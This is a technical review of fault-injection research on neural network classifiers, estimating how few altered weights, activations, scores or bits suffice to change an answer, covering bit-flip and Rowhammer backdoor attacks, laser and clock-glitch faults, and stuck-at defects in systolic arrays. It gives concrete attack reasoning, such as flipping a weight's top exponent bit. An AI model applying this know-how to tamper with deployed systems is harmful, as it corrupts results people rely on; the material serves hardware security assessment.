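Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, treated the task as an optimisation problem over R images. The modified network must assign S of them to chosen wrong classes and keep the correct answers for the other R − S. The attack looks for parameter changes δ that minimise

D(δ) + G(θ + δ),

where θ stands for the original parameters. D measures either the number of changed parameters or the Euclidean length of the change. G adds up a penalty for each image:

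c × max(highest score of any other class − score of the required class, 0)

The required class is the chosen target for the S images and the correct class for the rest, and c sets how much each image counts. If classes A, B and C score 12, 9 and −3 and C is the required class, the penalty is 15c. It falls to zero when C's score equals the highest score.

The number of changed parameters is hard to minimize with gradients because it jumps by one as soon as a parameter changes at all. Zhao and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers, which works with two copies of the changes. In the first copy, the method keeps or drops each parameter's proposed change v separately. Keeping it adds 1 to the count, and dropping it adds a penalty of ρv²/2 for differing from the second copy, where ρ is a constant. The method therefore keeps only changes for which v² exceeds 2/ρ. If ρ is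 2, it keeps those larger than 1 in magnitude.

The solver then adjusts the second copy along the gradient of the image penalties, while another term keeps it close to the first. It also keeps a running record of the difference between the copies and uses that record in the next round to pull them together.

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on two classifiers with the same design, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST collection, 99.5% accuracy) and one for CIFAR-10 (79.5%). In the digit network, they first changed one fully connected layer at a time, with no other images to protect:

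| Layer | Parameters in the layer | Changed for 1 image | Changed for 4 images | Changed for 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fully connected | 205,000 | 14,016 | 40,649 | 120,597 |
| Second fully connected | 40,200 | 5,390 | 14,086 | 34,069 |
| Last fully connected | 2,010 | 222 | 682 | 1,755 |

They attribute the lower counts in the last layer to its more direct influence on the output. Size probably matters too, because the last layer has about a hundredth as many parameters as the first. The changes for one image make up 6.8%, 13.4% and 11.0% of the parameters in their respective layers, so by this measure the last layer wasn't the easiest to attack.

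For one image, the solver changed 236 weights when it could change only last-layer weights, and two biases when it could change only biases. For two images, it needed 458 weights or four biases. For four images, it found no solution that changed only biases.

Changing biases can't always give several images their own target classes, because each bias adds the same amount to a class score for every image. Suppose we want one image classified as C and another as D. C's bias must rise enough relative to D's to put C ahead on the first image, but not so much that D falls behind on the second. This is possible only if C's score minus D's score was already higher for the first image than for the second. Each additional image with its own target adds more such conditions.

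### Why one changed parameter is enough

The 2,010 parameters of the last layer are 200 × 10 weights and 10 biases, so the solver was allowed to change the biases. It returned a solution that changes 222 parameters, 111 times as many as the two biases that would have been enough. Raising the target's bias alone also works, so the minimum is one parameter.

The solver's method probably explains both numbers. To close the gap between two classes, the gradient raises one class's bias and lowers the other's by the same amount, so two biases change. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the activation that weight multiplies, so every nonzero activation changes a weight in each class. With 200 activations, up to 400 weights can change. The threshold removes small changes, but the solver does not test whether one large change could replace a few hundred moderate ones.

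A single weight can replace them. If the activation is 0.5 and the target class's score is 15 below the highest, raising the target's weight on that activation by slightly more than 30 makes its score the highest. Zhao and colleagues allow any value that the number format can hold, so their fault model permits this change. For one image, when no other images' classifications need to be preserved, the minimum in the last layer is therefore one parameter, whatever the target class, and changing it corrupts only one term in one sum. That parameter can always be a bias, and it can be a weight if at least one activation entering the layer is nonzero.

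The figures of 5,390 and 14,016 are probably just as loose. The second fully connected layer feeds 200 activations into the last one. If the network uses ReLU, one large bias or weight can drive any of these activations high enough that the network outputs the class with the largest weight for that activation. Changing a single parameter in the second layer can therefore produce any class that has the largest weight for at least one of the 200 activations. Anyone with access to the weights can quickly check which classes these are. A change in the first layer has to pass through another set of neurons, so finding out which classes it can produce requires a calculation of the whole network.

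The counts with protected images are further evidence that the solver stops well above the minimum. Protecting nine other images raised the number of changed parameters for one misclassified digit from 222 to 1,026, as expected. But when Zhao and colleagues increased R from 200 to 1,000, the counts for one, two and four misclassified digits tended to fall. They suggest that protecting more images keeps the modified network closer to the original, so it needs fewer changes. That may explain how the solver behaves, but the minimum cannot fall if the larger set includes the smaller one, because any change that protects all 1,000 images also protects the 200 among them.

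Minimising the number of changed parameters made the changes larger overall. With one misclassified digit and nine protected ones, this approach changed 1,026 parameters by a total Euclidean distance of 863, while minimising the distance instead changed 1,431 parameters by a total of 393.

### Faults that last for only one inference

An attacker who alters stored parameters and wants to avoid notice has to protect the rest of the test set. Zhao and colleagues measured how well their attack does this:

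| Images in the calculation (R) | Digits, 1 misclassified | Digits, 16 misclassified | CIFAR-10, 1 misclassified | CIFAR-10, 16 misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.2% | 29.7% | 57.7% | 18.3% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 35.4% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 76.4% |

Each figure is the modified network's accuracy on the full test set, where the attack tries to misclassify S images and protect R − S others. When the attack made a single targeted change and protected only 49 other images, the digit network lost 14 points of accuracy. With 999 protected images, the loss was 0.8 points for digits and 1.0 for CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues report that the 2017 attack's best results were losses of 3.86 points for digits and 2.35 for CIFAR-10.

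They also found a limit of about ten hidden misclassifications. The attack almost always succeeded for fewer than ten images, but when they tried more, only about ten were misclassified as intended. They interpret this as the network's tolerance for such faults. The experiment changed only the last layer and used one solver, so it doesn't rule out more than ten, and networks with more parameters in that layer may have a higher limit.

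The accuracy loss and the limit of ten don't matter for a fault that is active during only one inference. If the output bias for C is 22 too high while the network processes one image and then returns to normal, the network classifies that image as C and its other answers stay the same. The relevant case for a temporary fault is therefore S = R = 1, for which one parameter is enough. Stealthy attacks change more parameters because their faults stay in place while the network processes other images.

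Dumont and colleagues used a laser to produce temporary faults of this kind on a 32-bit microcontroller. They set a chosen bit to 1 while the chip read a word from Flash memory, which left the stored word intact. They set two bits at once by adding a second beam. They tested fixed words instead of a neural network, and they never managed to turn a 1 into a 0. Being able to change bits only from 0 to 1 is a small restriction for floating-point parameters, because that change in the exponent causes the large increases.

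### Changing one image's class with bit flips

A free choice of value is a generous assumption, and the count rises when each fault can flip only one bit of an 8-bit weight. Bai and colleagues studied this case. They sent one chosen image at a time to a chosen class by flipping bits in the last-layer weights of the original and target classes, while trying to preserve the answers for other images. They compared their method with earlier attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

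| Attack | 8-bit ResNet-18, average flips | Success | 8-bit VGG, average flips | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 7.37 | 100% | 69.89 | 100% |
| Gradient descent attack | 18.54 | 100% | 197.05 | 100% |
| T-BFA | 24.57 | 79.3% | 363.78 | 84.5% |
| Fault sneaking attack | 441.21 | 99.7% | 1,030.03 | 100% |

The T-BFA attack selects its bits with a heuristic search. On ResNet-18, the fault sneaking attack needed about sixty times as many flips as the method of Bai and colleagues for the same images, which again shows how much the count can depend on the search method. Bai and colleagues think that VGG needs more flips because it is much wider, but their average rose only from 7.37 to 8.48 flips on a ResNet of twice the usual width.

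In the last layer, 7.37 flips correspond to at most 7.37 wrong products on average, and fewer if several flips are in the same weight. *SANAI* (2026), a paper on protecting weights with error-correcting codes, reports that 97% of T-BFA's flips land in the classifier weights, so much the same conversion applies to T-BFA. Using 4-bit weights barely changed the average for ResNet-18, which was 7.96 flips. This may be because the sign bit covers half the range of a weight in both formats.

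A temporary fault may need fewer than 7.37 bit flips to change the answer. Bai and colleagues' method keeps other images correctly classified and pushes the original class below its former runner-up, neither of which is needed to change one answer. Without these conditions, the sorting procedure described earlier for the last layer also works for bit flips in integer weights. Each flip changes one class score by a fixed amount (the value of the bit times the weight step times the activation), and these changes add up, even within the same weight.

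### Ruining a whole network with bit flips

The best-known bit-flip attack instead aims to make the whole network useless. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) used gradients to rank the bits of an 8-bit ResNet-18 and a progressive search to select the most damaging ones. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point.

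The answer must have changed from right to wrong for at least 69.7% of the test images, so each of those images needs at most 13 wrong weights to change its answer. The number of wrong products is much less certain, because a weight in ResNet-18's first layer enters up to 12,544 products per image, one for each position in a 112×112 map, while a weight in the last layer enters one. Thirteen corrupted weights can therefore produce anything from 13 to about 163,000 wrong products per image.

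Other networks needed even fewer bit flips. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an earlier study of eleven architectures with quantised weights, in which 2 to 24 flips were enough to compromise a model. Two flips reduced the accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier, by more than 75%. For many images, then, corrupting at most two weights is enough to change the output, although those weights can be used in many products.

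### Single-bit attacks

Networks with floating-point weights can fail after a single bit flip. In a 2019 evaluation of bitwise corruptions that *SNIFF* calls comprehensive, Hong and colleagues found that flipping one bit in a weight could ruin a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Dumont and colleagues report that Rakin and colleagues could disable a ResNet trained on ImageNet by flipping the highest exponent bit of a random weight. Rakin's group chose to attack 8-bit weights partly because floating-point weights made the task too easy. Such a flip can corrupt one product or thousands, depending on the layer.

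Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, describe OneFlip, an attack meant to affect only specially prepared inputs. It flips one bit of one last-layer weight in an FP32 network, which makes the network assign those inputs to a chosen class. On four image datasets, the attack succeeded for an average of 99.6% of prepared inputs and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.06%. Earlier attacks of this type needed roughly ten to a hundred flips. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) extends the result to quantised classifiers, with an average success rate of 98.9% and no measurable average loss of accuracy.

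OneFlip corrupts one product per image, but it is weaker evidence about unmodified images than its success rate suggests, because most of the effect comes from the altered input. In an example from Li, Meng and colleagues, the flip changes a weight from 0.75 to 1.5, and the prepared input raises the activation from 0.1 to 10, so the product is 7.5 too large. On an ordinary image with an activation of 0.1, the same flip adds only 0.075, which is rarely enough to change the answer.

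Li, Meng and colleagues also describe an attack by other researchers that makes a network misclassify one specific, unmodified image by flipping a single bit. The attacker first interferes with training to bring the network close to changing its answer, so one flip is enough.

A fault that lasts for only one inference can change a network's answer with a single flipped bit and a single wrong product, without a prepared input or altered training. Flipping the top exponent bit of the same weight changes 0.75 to about 2.5 × 10³⁸. With an activation of 0.1, the product becomes about 2.5 × 10³⁷, and the weight's class wins by an enormous margin. An attacker who leaves the fault in place has to avoid this bit, because flipping it would send almost every image with a positive activation at this weight to the same class.

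## The fewest changed activations and output scores

A single wrong weight in a convolutional layer can corrupt thousands of activations, so attacks on stored parameters are a poor guide to how many wrong activations it takes to change an answer. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) left the weights unchanged and searched for the fewest neurons whose outputs a tampered chip would have to alter to change the answer for one selected image. The alterations applied only to that image, and the networks' answers on the rest of the test set stayed the same.

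The experiments used two kinds of small network in software, each with seven layers and ten classes. One classifies handwritten digits from MNIST with over 99% accuracy, and the other classifies small photographs from CIFAR-10 with over 80% accuracy. The number of altered neurons is an average over at least 1,000 runs of each experiment.

### How derivatives rank the neurons

The search starts from the derivative of each class score with respect to each neuron's activation in the chosen layer, which is how fast the score changes as the activation changes. A layer of 150 neurons in a ten-class network has 1,500 of these derivatives. Clements and Lao adapted the method from an attack on images that tries to alter as few pixels as possible.

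For an untargeted change, a neuron ranks highly if raising its activation lowers the original class's score and raises the other scores. Suppose raising one neuron's activation by 1 lowers the original score by 0.4 and raises another score by 0.1, while raising a second neuron's activation by 1 lowers the original score by 0.1 and raises the other by 0.5. If both effects count equally, the second neuron ranks higher, with 0.6 against 0.5. The search raises the top-ranked neuron's activation a little, recalculates the derivatives, and repeats until the answer changes. For a targeted change, a neuron ranks highly if changing its activation raises the target's score and lowers all the others, and the search can lower activations as well as raise them.

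Clements and Lao ran the search with bounded and unbounded activations. In the bounded case, the neurons use the activation function tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. An altered activation has to stay in that range, so it can deviate by at most 2, and once a neuron reaches the limit, the search has to alter others. In the unbounded case, the neurons use ReLU, which has no upper limit, though Clements and Lao note that real hardware would still impose one through its number format.

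### How many neurons the search altered

The paper gives its results as shares of each layer. Multiplying them by the layer sizes gives these averages for ReLU networks and ordinary test images:

| Layer | Digits: neurons | Any wrong class | Chosen class | Photographs: neurons | Any wrong class | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,680 | 27 | 28 | 28,800 | 81 | 98 |
| 2 | 31,360 | 25 | 19 | 50,176 | 216 | 266 |
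| 3 | 11,760 | 5 | 16 | 18,432 | 66 | 98 |
| 4 | 15,680 | 20 | 14 | 2,048 | 9 | 14 |
| 5 | 5,880 | 2 | 23 | 1,024 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 150 | 1 | 3 | 180 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 (output) | 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

In the fifth layer of the digit network, an untargeted change required changing 0.03% of the neurons, or about 2, and a targeted change required changing 0.39%, or about 23. Clements and Lao's abstract gives 0.03% as the share needed to reach a specified class, but their results table and discussion give it for an untargeted change. The abstract therefore understates the share of neurons the search needed for a targeted change by a factor of 13.

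In the sixth layer, an untargeted change required changing 0.67% of 150 neurons in one network and 0.55% of 180 in the other, which is about one neuron in each. Since no image can need fewer than one, an average of one means that a single neuron was enough for practically every image. This agrees with the earlier calculation for activations that enter the last layer. At the output, an untargeted change required changing 10% of the neurons, or one of the ten scores, and a targeted change in the digit network required changing 22.17%, or about two.

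One wrong product is enough to raise an activation, so two wrong products are enough to alter two neurons in the fifth layer if the accumulator can hold the sums. The next layer then uses the two altered activations in 300 products, but the hardware can calculate all 300 correctly from the wrong inputs.

### Why the share rises while the number falls

The percentage of changed activations in each layer rises towards the output mainly because later layers have fewer neurons. In the digit network, one neuron is 0.003% of the second layer but 10% of the output layer.

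The number of altered neurons tends to fall in later layers because their activations affect the scores more directly, as in the random injection experiments. But for a targeted change in the digit network, the search altered more neurons in the fifth layer than in the fourth.

### Why the true minimums are probably lower

These counts are upper bounds, and some are clearly too high. In the second and fourth layers of the digit network, the search altered more neurons for an untargeted change than for a targeted one. For the same image, the true minimum for an untargeted change can't be higher than for a targeted one, because any change that produces a chosen wrong class also counts as an untargeted change.

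The ranking formula may be partly responsible. For an untargeted change, it adds up the increases in all the other scores, although only one class has to overtake the original. A neuron that raises nine scores by 0.1 each gets 0.9 points, while a neuron that raises only the runner-up's score by 0.8 gets 0.8 points. The first neuron ranks higher, but the second closes the gap between the runner-up and the original class eight times as fast. The targeted search could also lower activations, which gave it an advantage.

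The targeted counts at the output are also higher than the minimum. If scores can take any value, changing one is enough, because the target's score can be raised above all the others. The search changed between two and three scores on average. Its ranking also favors lowering the original class's score, so it tends to change both that score and the target's. Similarly, the fault sneaking attack changed two output biases where one would have been enough.

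In hidden layers, changing one activation is probably also enough to change the predicted class if the change can be any size, at least for an untargeted change. If one activation keeps growing in a network built from weighted sums, ReLU and max pooling, every class score eventually changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate ends up with the highest score. For example, suppose the original class leads another class by 10, and raising one neuron's activation by d adds 0.1d to the original class's score and 0.3d to the other's. The other class overtakes the original once d exceeds 50.

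A neuron cannot change the answer this way if the original class has the highest rate, or if the neuron's only effect is to switch later neurons off. But a layer with thousands of neurons very likely contains at least one that favours another class. One could check this by raising each neuron separately to a very large value. For the fifth layer of the digit network, that takes 5,880 partial runs per image, which is little computation. The search by Clements and Lao can miss such a neuron because it takes small steps and switches to another neuron as soon as the ranking changes.

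### How the limit and the image change the count

Clements and Lao compared the bounded and unbounded cases using randomly generated images and targeted changes:

| Layer | Digits, tanh | Digits, ReLU | Photographs, tanh | Photographs, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 9 | 60 | 26 |
| 2 | 31 | 13 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 46 | 16 | 28 | 17 |
| 4 | 34 | 11 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 89 | 5 | 47 | 3 |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 24 | 3 |

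The tanh networks needed from 1.5 to about 17 times as many altered neurons as the ReLU networks, depending on the hidden layer. The limit on the altered value explains only part of this difference. Training with tanh also produces different weights than training with ReLU, and the tanh functions in later layers compress an error before it reaches the scores.

Changing one value can be enough to change a network's output, even when the size of the change is tightly limited. An image's pixels are the values that enter the first layer, and each has a fixed range. According to Dumont and colleagues, an attack that changes one pixel succeeds on about 30% of images in benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, and another that changes at most ten pixels succeeds on more than 95%. They also flipped one bit in one pixel of two photographs, which changed a ResNet's answer from deer to cat for one and from truck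 to ship for the other. Averages like those in the tables can therefore hide images for which changing one bounded value is enough.

The choice of image can matter as much as the limit. In the second layer of the photograph network with ReLU, a targeted change required altering about 30 neurons for random images and 266 for ordinary test images, probably because a trained network has larger margins on images that resemble its training data than on noise. In the sixth layer of the digit network, however, the count was about four for random images and about three for test images. Someone assessing hardware should therefore use images like those the network will process, and look at the lowest count among them as well as the average.

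### Laser faults with no choice of value

Clements and Lao assumed that the tampered hardware can set an activation to any permitted value. Physical faults usually offer much less choice. Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepLaser*, ran a small network with 12 hidden neurons on a microcontroller and fired a laser at the chip while it calculated one of the hidden activations. The pulse made the processor skip an instruction, and the result depended on the activation function:

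| Activation function | Correct output | Output after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | y | 0 |
| Sigmoid | y | 1 − y |
| Tanh | y | −y |

They also tried softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, but the faults produced either no output or invalid values.

Breier and colleagues then simulated these faults in larger digit classifiers with four hidden layers. They varied the size of the last hidden layer from 15 to 80 neurons, chose which of its neurons to corrupt at random, and tested 800 inputs. To change the answer more than half the time, they had to corrupt at least half of the layer's neurons (40 of 80) if the neurons used sigmoid or tanh, and at least three quarters (60 of 80) if they used ReLU.

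Dumont and colleagues give a lower figure of up to 40% of the neurons for a misclassification rate of 50%. They take it from *Security Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Resistance Against Laser Fault Injection* (Hou, Breier and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that compared several attack strategies.

These shares are so high largely because the neurons were chosen at random. The winning class's lead over another class is the sum of the contributions from all the activations, plus a difference in biases that we can ignore here. Setting a random fraction of the activations to zero removes, on average, the same fraction of the lead. With three quarters of the neurons at zero, a quarter of the lead remains on average, and the answer changes only if the random choice removes enough of the contributions that favour the winner.

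Reversing the sign of a fraction f of the tanh activations reduces the lead, on average, to 1 − 2f of its original value. At f = ½ the average lead is zero, which is consistent with the finding that corrupting about half the neurons is enough to change the output. With sigmoid activations, the part of the lead that depends on the image shrinks in the same way.

Far fewer activations need to be corrupted when the neurons are chosen than when they are random. Suppose the winner leads by 10, with contributions of 25 in its favour and 15 against, and the three largest in its favour are 4, 3.5 and 3. Forcing those three activations to zero removes 10.5 from the lead, which is enough to change the answer. The sorting procedure described earlier finds such neurons directly. *Physical security of deep learning on edge devices* (2021) also studies both cases, with the same kinds of laser fault at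 random locations and at locations found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies its best candidates.

A few well-chosen faults in the hidden layers can change a trained network's output. Dumont and colleagues argue that attacking these layers takes many faults because trained networks tolerate disturbances, but that is a fair description only of random faults.

### Freedom over the value compared with the number of values

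In the last hidden layer of the digit classifiers, Clements and Lao needed to alter less than 1% of the ReLU neurons for an untargeted change, while Breier and colleagues needed at least 75%. Clements and Lao chose which neurons to alter as well as their new values, so the difference can't be attributed to the choice of values alone.

Comparing the activation functions within each study separates the two effects better. When Clements and Lao could choose the values, ReLU was easier to attack than tanh, requiring four altered neurons in the digit network's last hidden layer instead of 12. With Breier and colleagues' laser faults, ReLU was harder to attack. Clements and Lao selected the neurons for both functions, and Breier and colleagues picked them at random for both, so the choice of neurons doesn't explain the reversal.

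The values that each fault can produce do explain it. A free fault can raise a ReLU activation without limit, but can move a tanh activation by at most 2. The laser fault can only lower a ReLU activation to zero, which has no effect if it is already zero, but can move a tanh activation from 1 to −1.

When a fault can produce only certain values, corrupting more activations or products can't always make up for that limit. In the earlier three-class example, setting one activation freely made class B win, but forcing any number of activations to zero could not. The number of corruptions needed under one fault model therefore doesn't indicate the number needed under another unless the second fault can produce the same values.

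### Changing the scores or the final comparison

A fault can make a chosen class win by raising only that class's output score. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) report that tampered hardware produced the attacker's chosen class for nearly all specially prepared inputs by directly altering the output scores, in networks for tasks ranging from MNIST to ImageNet.

A fault that can only force a score to zero is weaker. If the scores are 12, 9 and −3, zeroing the first makes the second class win. If they are 12, −1 and −3, the first class still wins after its score is zeroed.

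The answer can also change when every score is correct. The hardware compares the scores to find the largest, an operation called argmax. Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025), in *Precision Strike*, disturbed this comparison with a single clock glitch, a brief irregularity in the signal that sets the circuit's pace. The network ran on an FPGA, a chip that users can reconfigure after manufacture. The glitch made the comparison skip one chosen class, so the network gave images of that class a different label. This worked in 80% to 87% of attempts, depending on the class, and caused no errors for images of the other classes.

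Malik and colleagues call the attack targeted because they choose which class the network will fail to recognise. They don't choose which wrong answer it gives instead, so in the terms used here the change is untargeted.

They also report that accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. The last two figures probably describe accuracy on the skipped class, because they equal 94.7% minus the success rates of 87% and 80%. They can't be accuracy over all ten classes if the other nine were unaffected, because losing one class would lower overall accuracy by only about ten percentage points.

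In this attack, none of the products, activations or scores are wrong. A minimum count of arithmetic errors therefore doesn't cover the comparison circuit, which needs its own assessment. Dumont and colleagues had expected faults at the end of a network to be hard to time, because an inference doesn't always take the same number of steps. The glitch experiment shows that such a fault can be timed on at least one accelerator.

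### What carries over to larger networks

The results for the last layer follow from arithmetic, so they don't depend on the size of the network. With a thousand classes, one large enough score still determines the predicted class. The percentages change, though, because one score is then 0.1% of the output layer instead of 10%.

Counts for earlier layers are much less transferable. For an untargeted change, the photograph network needed more altered neurons than the digit network in its first three layers, fewer in the fourth, and about the same number in the fifth and sixth. The two networks differ in their images, layer sizes and accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how the count grows with size. The count also depends on architecture. ResNet-50 averages each channel over 49 positions before its last layer, so an error in one of those activations shrinks to a forty-ninth of its size.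 In INT8, where each activation has a narrow range, this could raise the minimum considerably. In FP16 or FP32, an exponent error can easily remain large after the averaging. In some of the random injections described earlier, one wrong activation changed ResNet-50's answer.

Experiments on large networks in real hardware give much looser bounds. *Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection* describes clock glitches that corrupted intermediate results in nine ImageNet classifiers on an FPGA. When the attacker knew nothing about the networks, glitches in 10% of the computing cycles made eight of the nine classifiers misclassify more than 98% of images. When the attacker knew the network and the inputs, glitches in at most 1.7% of the cycles were enough to change the answer for every ResNet-50 test image. ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion products per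 image, so 1.7% of the cycles could contain nearly 70 million of them, although a glitch may not corrupt every product in its cycle.

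## Permanent faults in multiply-accumulate units that are used many times

A manufacturing defect or a worn-out transistor can make one multiply-accumulate unit give wrong results for as long as the chip is in use. An accelerator reuses each unit many times during a single inference, so one defect can corrupt many products. The number of corrupted products depends on the schedule that assigns weights to units.

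### How many products one unit calculates

A systolic array is a grid of multiply-accumulate units that pass data only to their neighbours. *FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026) describes the weight-stationary version, which it calls the dominant one in commercial AI accelerators. The hardware first loads one weight into each unit. Activations then enter the rows from the left and move one unit to the right per clock cycle. Each unit multiplies the passing activation by its weight, adds the product to the partial sum from the unit above, and sends the result to the unit below. The value that leaves the bottom of a column is the weighted sum for one neuron.

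A 256×256 array holds 65,536 weights at a time. A fully connected layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs has about 4.2 million, so the hardware splits the weight matrix into 8 × 8 = 64 tiles, runs them one after another and adds up the partial results for each neuron. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, point out that a given weight always goes to the same unit. With rows, columns, inputs and outputs numbered from zero, the unit in row 5 and column 10 handles inputs 5, 261, 517 and so on for outputs 10, 266, 522 and so on. A fault in this unit can therefore corrupt 64 products per input vector, eight in each of eight sums. Four faulty units can corrupt 256 products, or 0.006% of the layer's total.

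Convolutional layers reuse the units far more. In the schedule of Zhang, Gu and colleagues, rows correspond to input channels and columns to output channels, so one unit handles all nine weights of the 3×3 filter between an input channel and an output channel. In the earlier example with 56×56 maps, each weight is used in up to 3,136 products. One faulty unit can therefore corrupt up to 9 × 3,136 = 28,224 products per image, all in one output channel.

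The count also depends on which part of the unit is faulty. Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults*, distinguish faults in weight registers, in the links that carry activations to the right, and in the links that carry partial sums down. For the layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs, the upper limits per input vector are:

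| Faulty part | In one pass | In all 64 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight register or multiplier | 1 product | 64 products, in 8 sums |
| Link to the unit below | 1 partial sum | 64 partial sums, for 8 neurons |
| Input register in the first column | 256 products | 16,384 products, in all 2,048 sums |

The figure in the last row is so much higher because all the multiply-accumulate units further along their row receive the same wrong activation. That figure corresponds to eight wrong activations, each used in 2,048 products.

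### Four faulty units in a speech recogniser

Zhang, Gu and colleagues designed a 256×256 array of multiply-accumulate units modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Unit, translated the design into logic gates, and simulated stuck-at faults in it. A stuck-at fault fixes a wire at 0 or 1, whatever value it should carry. They did not simulate faults in memory, which error-correcting codes can protect, or in control logic, which takes up little of the chip. One test network classified speech sounds from the TIMIT recordings. With four faulty units, its accuracy fell from 74.13% to 39.69%.

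The network has 1,845 inputs, three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons and 183 outputs, so it calculates about 12 million products in each forward pass. One unit calculates between 147 and 200 of them, depending on its position, so four faulty units can corrupt at most 800. This count treats a partial sum that a faulty adder gets wrong as one wrong product.

Accuracy fell by 34 points, so on average the network's answer changed from right to wrong on at least 34% of the test inputs. For each of those inputs, the minimum number of wrong products needed is at most 800 and probably far smaller, because the experiment doesn't show whether one faulty unit, or one product, would have been enough. Zhang, Gu and colleagues placed the faults at random and repeated each experiment ten times, and the average can hide large differences between placements. An average accuracy of about 40% could mean that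 half the placements did no harm and the other half lowered accuracy to 5%.

### Why high-order bits do most of the damage

Zhang, Gu and colleagues say the loss occurs because stuck-at faults often affect the high-order bits of a unit's output. With eight faulty units, many activations in the speech network were far larger than they should have been.

Reuse makes this worse because the errors from a stuck bit can add up. In the earlier INT8 example, one step of a product is worth 0.0005. If bit 14 of a unit's 16-bit product register is stuck at 1, every product from 0 to 16,383 steps comes out 16,384 steps too high, or 8.2 on the scale of the class scores. Negative products already have a 1 in that position, so they stay correct. In a last layer with 2,048 inputs, the unit contributes eight products to the score of each class it serves. If five of them are zero or positive, that score is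 41 too high, which is twice the margin of 20 used earlier. If bit 4 is stuck instead, the eight products can raise the score by at most 0.064.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues also tried bypassing the faulty units, which is equivalent to setting their products to zero. The speech network then lost almost no accuracy with a quarter of all units faulty, even without retraining. Bypassing removed about 3 million products per input at that fault rate, but it reduced accuracy less than a few hundred wrong products had.

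Errors in high-order bits may do the most harm even if defects corrupt other bits more often. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated stuck-at faults in the gates of a data-centre graphics chip while it ran 63 small test programs. Of 600 million wrong values, 50.68% had become zero and 1.01% were infinity or NaN. Among the remaining values, fewer than 40% had only one wrong bit, and errors became rarer towards the top bit. Flipping one random bit per value is therefore a poor way to simulate this kind of defect.

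Faults in some of the chip's control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of their processor block's output. The experiment on the speech network didn't include these faults, so its results don't cover the defects that can corrupt the most values at once.

### When a stuck bit has no effect

A stuck bit has no effect when the correct value of that bit is the same as the stuck value. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Kundu, Soyyiğit and colleagues, 2020) formally models this condition for the weight register, the multiplier and the accumulator.

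Suppose a weight register should hold 5, or 0101 in binary. If bit 0 or bit 2 is stuck at 1, the weight stays correct. If bit 1 is stuck at 1, the weight becomes 7, and with an activation of 3 the product is 21 instead of 15. A wrong bit b in the weight register changes the product by 2^b times the activation, so an activation of zero masks the fault. A small layer that leaves the unit unused also masks it, and ReLU or rounding can remove an error later.

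A zero activation does not prevent an error if bit b of the multiplier's output is stuck at 1, because the product becomes 2^b instead of zero. For the same reason, Zhang, Gu and colleagues note that loading a zero weight into a faulty unit is not equivalent to bypassing it.

Kundu and colleagues also describe a "leaking effect", in which a unit with bit b stuck at 1 sends that 1 down the column even when it has nothing to calculate. For a layer of N neurons and a unit in row r, counted from the bottom, their model adds (2N − r) × 2^b to the column's result if the bit was already 1 in the correct value, plus another 2^b if it wasn't. With N = 4 and r = 4, the error is four or five times 2^b. Even a unit that the layer doesn't use can corrupt the result if it sits above the ones in use. An accumulator that ignores values arriving in idle cycles would not add these errors.

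A larger error is sometimes easier to mask. In the ten-bit accumulator that Kundu and colleagues modelled, four leaked copies of bit 8 add up to 1,024, which overflows to zero.

Kundu and colleagues calculated error probabilities for a 4×4 array with 4-bit weights and activations. The probability of a wrong output generally rose with the significance of the stuck bit and with the number of layers. However, they counted any change in the output values as an error, even if the predicted class stayed the same. They also ran a check on handwritten digits by altering stored weights in software. Fixing the top bit at 0 lowered accuracy from 97.72% to 10.15%, and fixing it at 1 lowered it to 11.13%, both close to random guessing. This check supports the ranking of the bits, but it didn't simulate individual units, so it doesn't show how much harm one faulty unit can do.

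### Stuck bits in floating-point arrays

Ait Alama and colleagues wrote a simulator that holds one bit at a constant value in one register or link of a floating-point array. They tested LeNet, AlexNet, VGG16 and a small digit classifier in FP32, FP16 and BF16, on arrays ranging from 8×8 for the digit classifier to 256×256 for VGG16.

Exponent bits stuck at 1 did the most damage. When the top exponent bit was stuck at 1 in the link below the first unit of the first row, VGG16's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.7% to 0.1%, which is chance level for a thousand classes. No partial sum reaches the first row from above, so this link carries only the unit's own products. The fault makes a product of 0.5 enormous, as in the earlier bit-flip example, but doesn't change a product of 3 because its top exponent bit is already 1.

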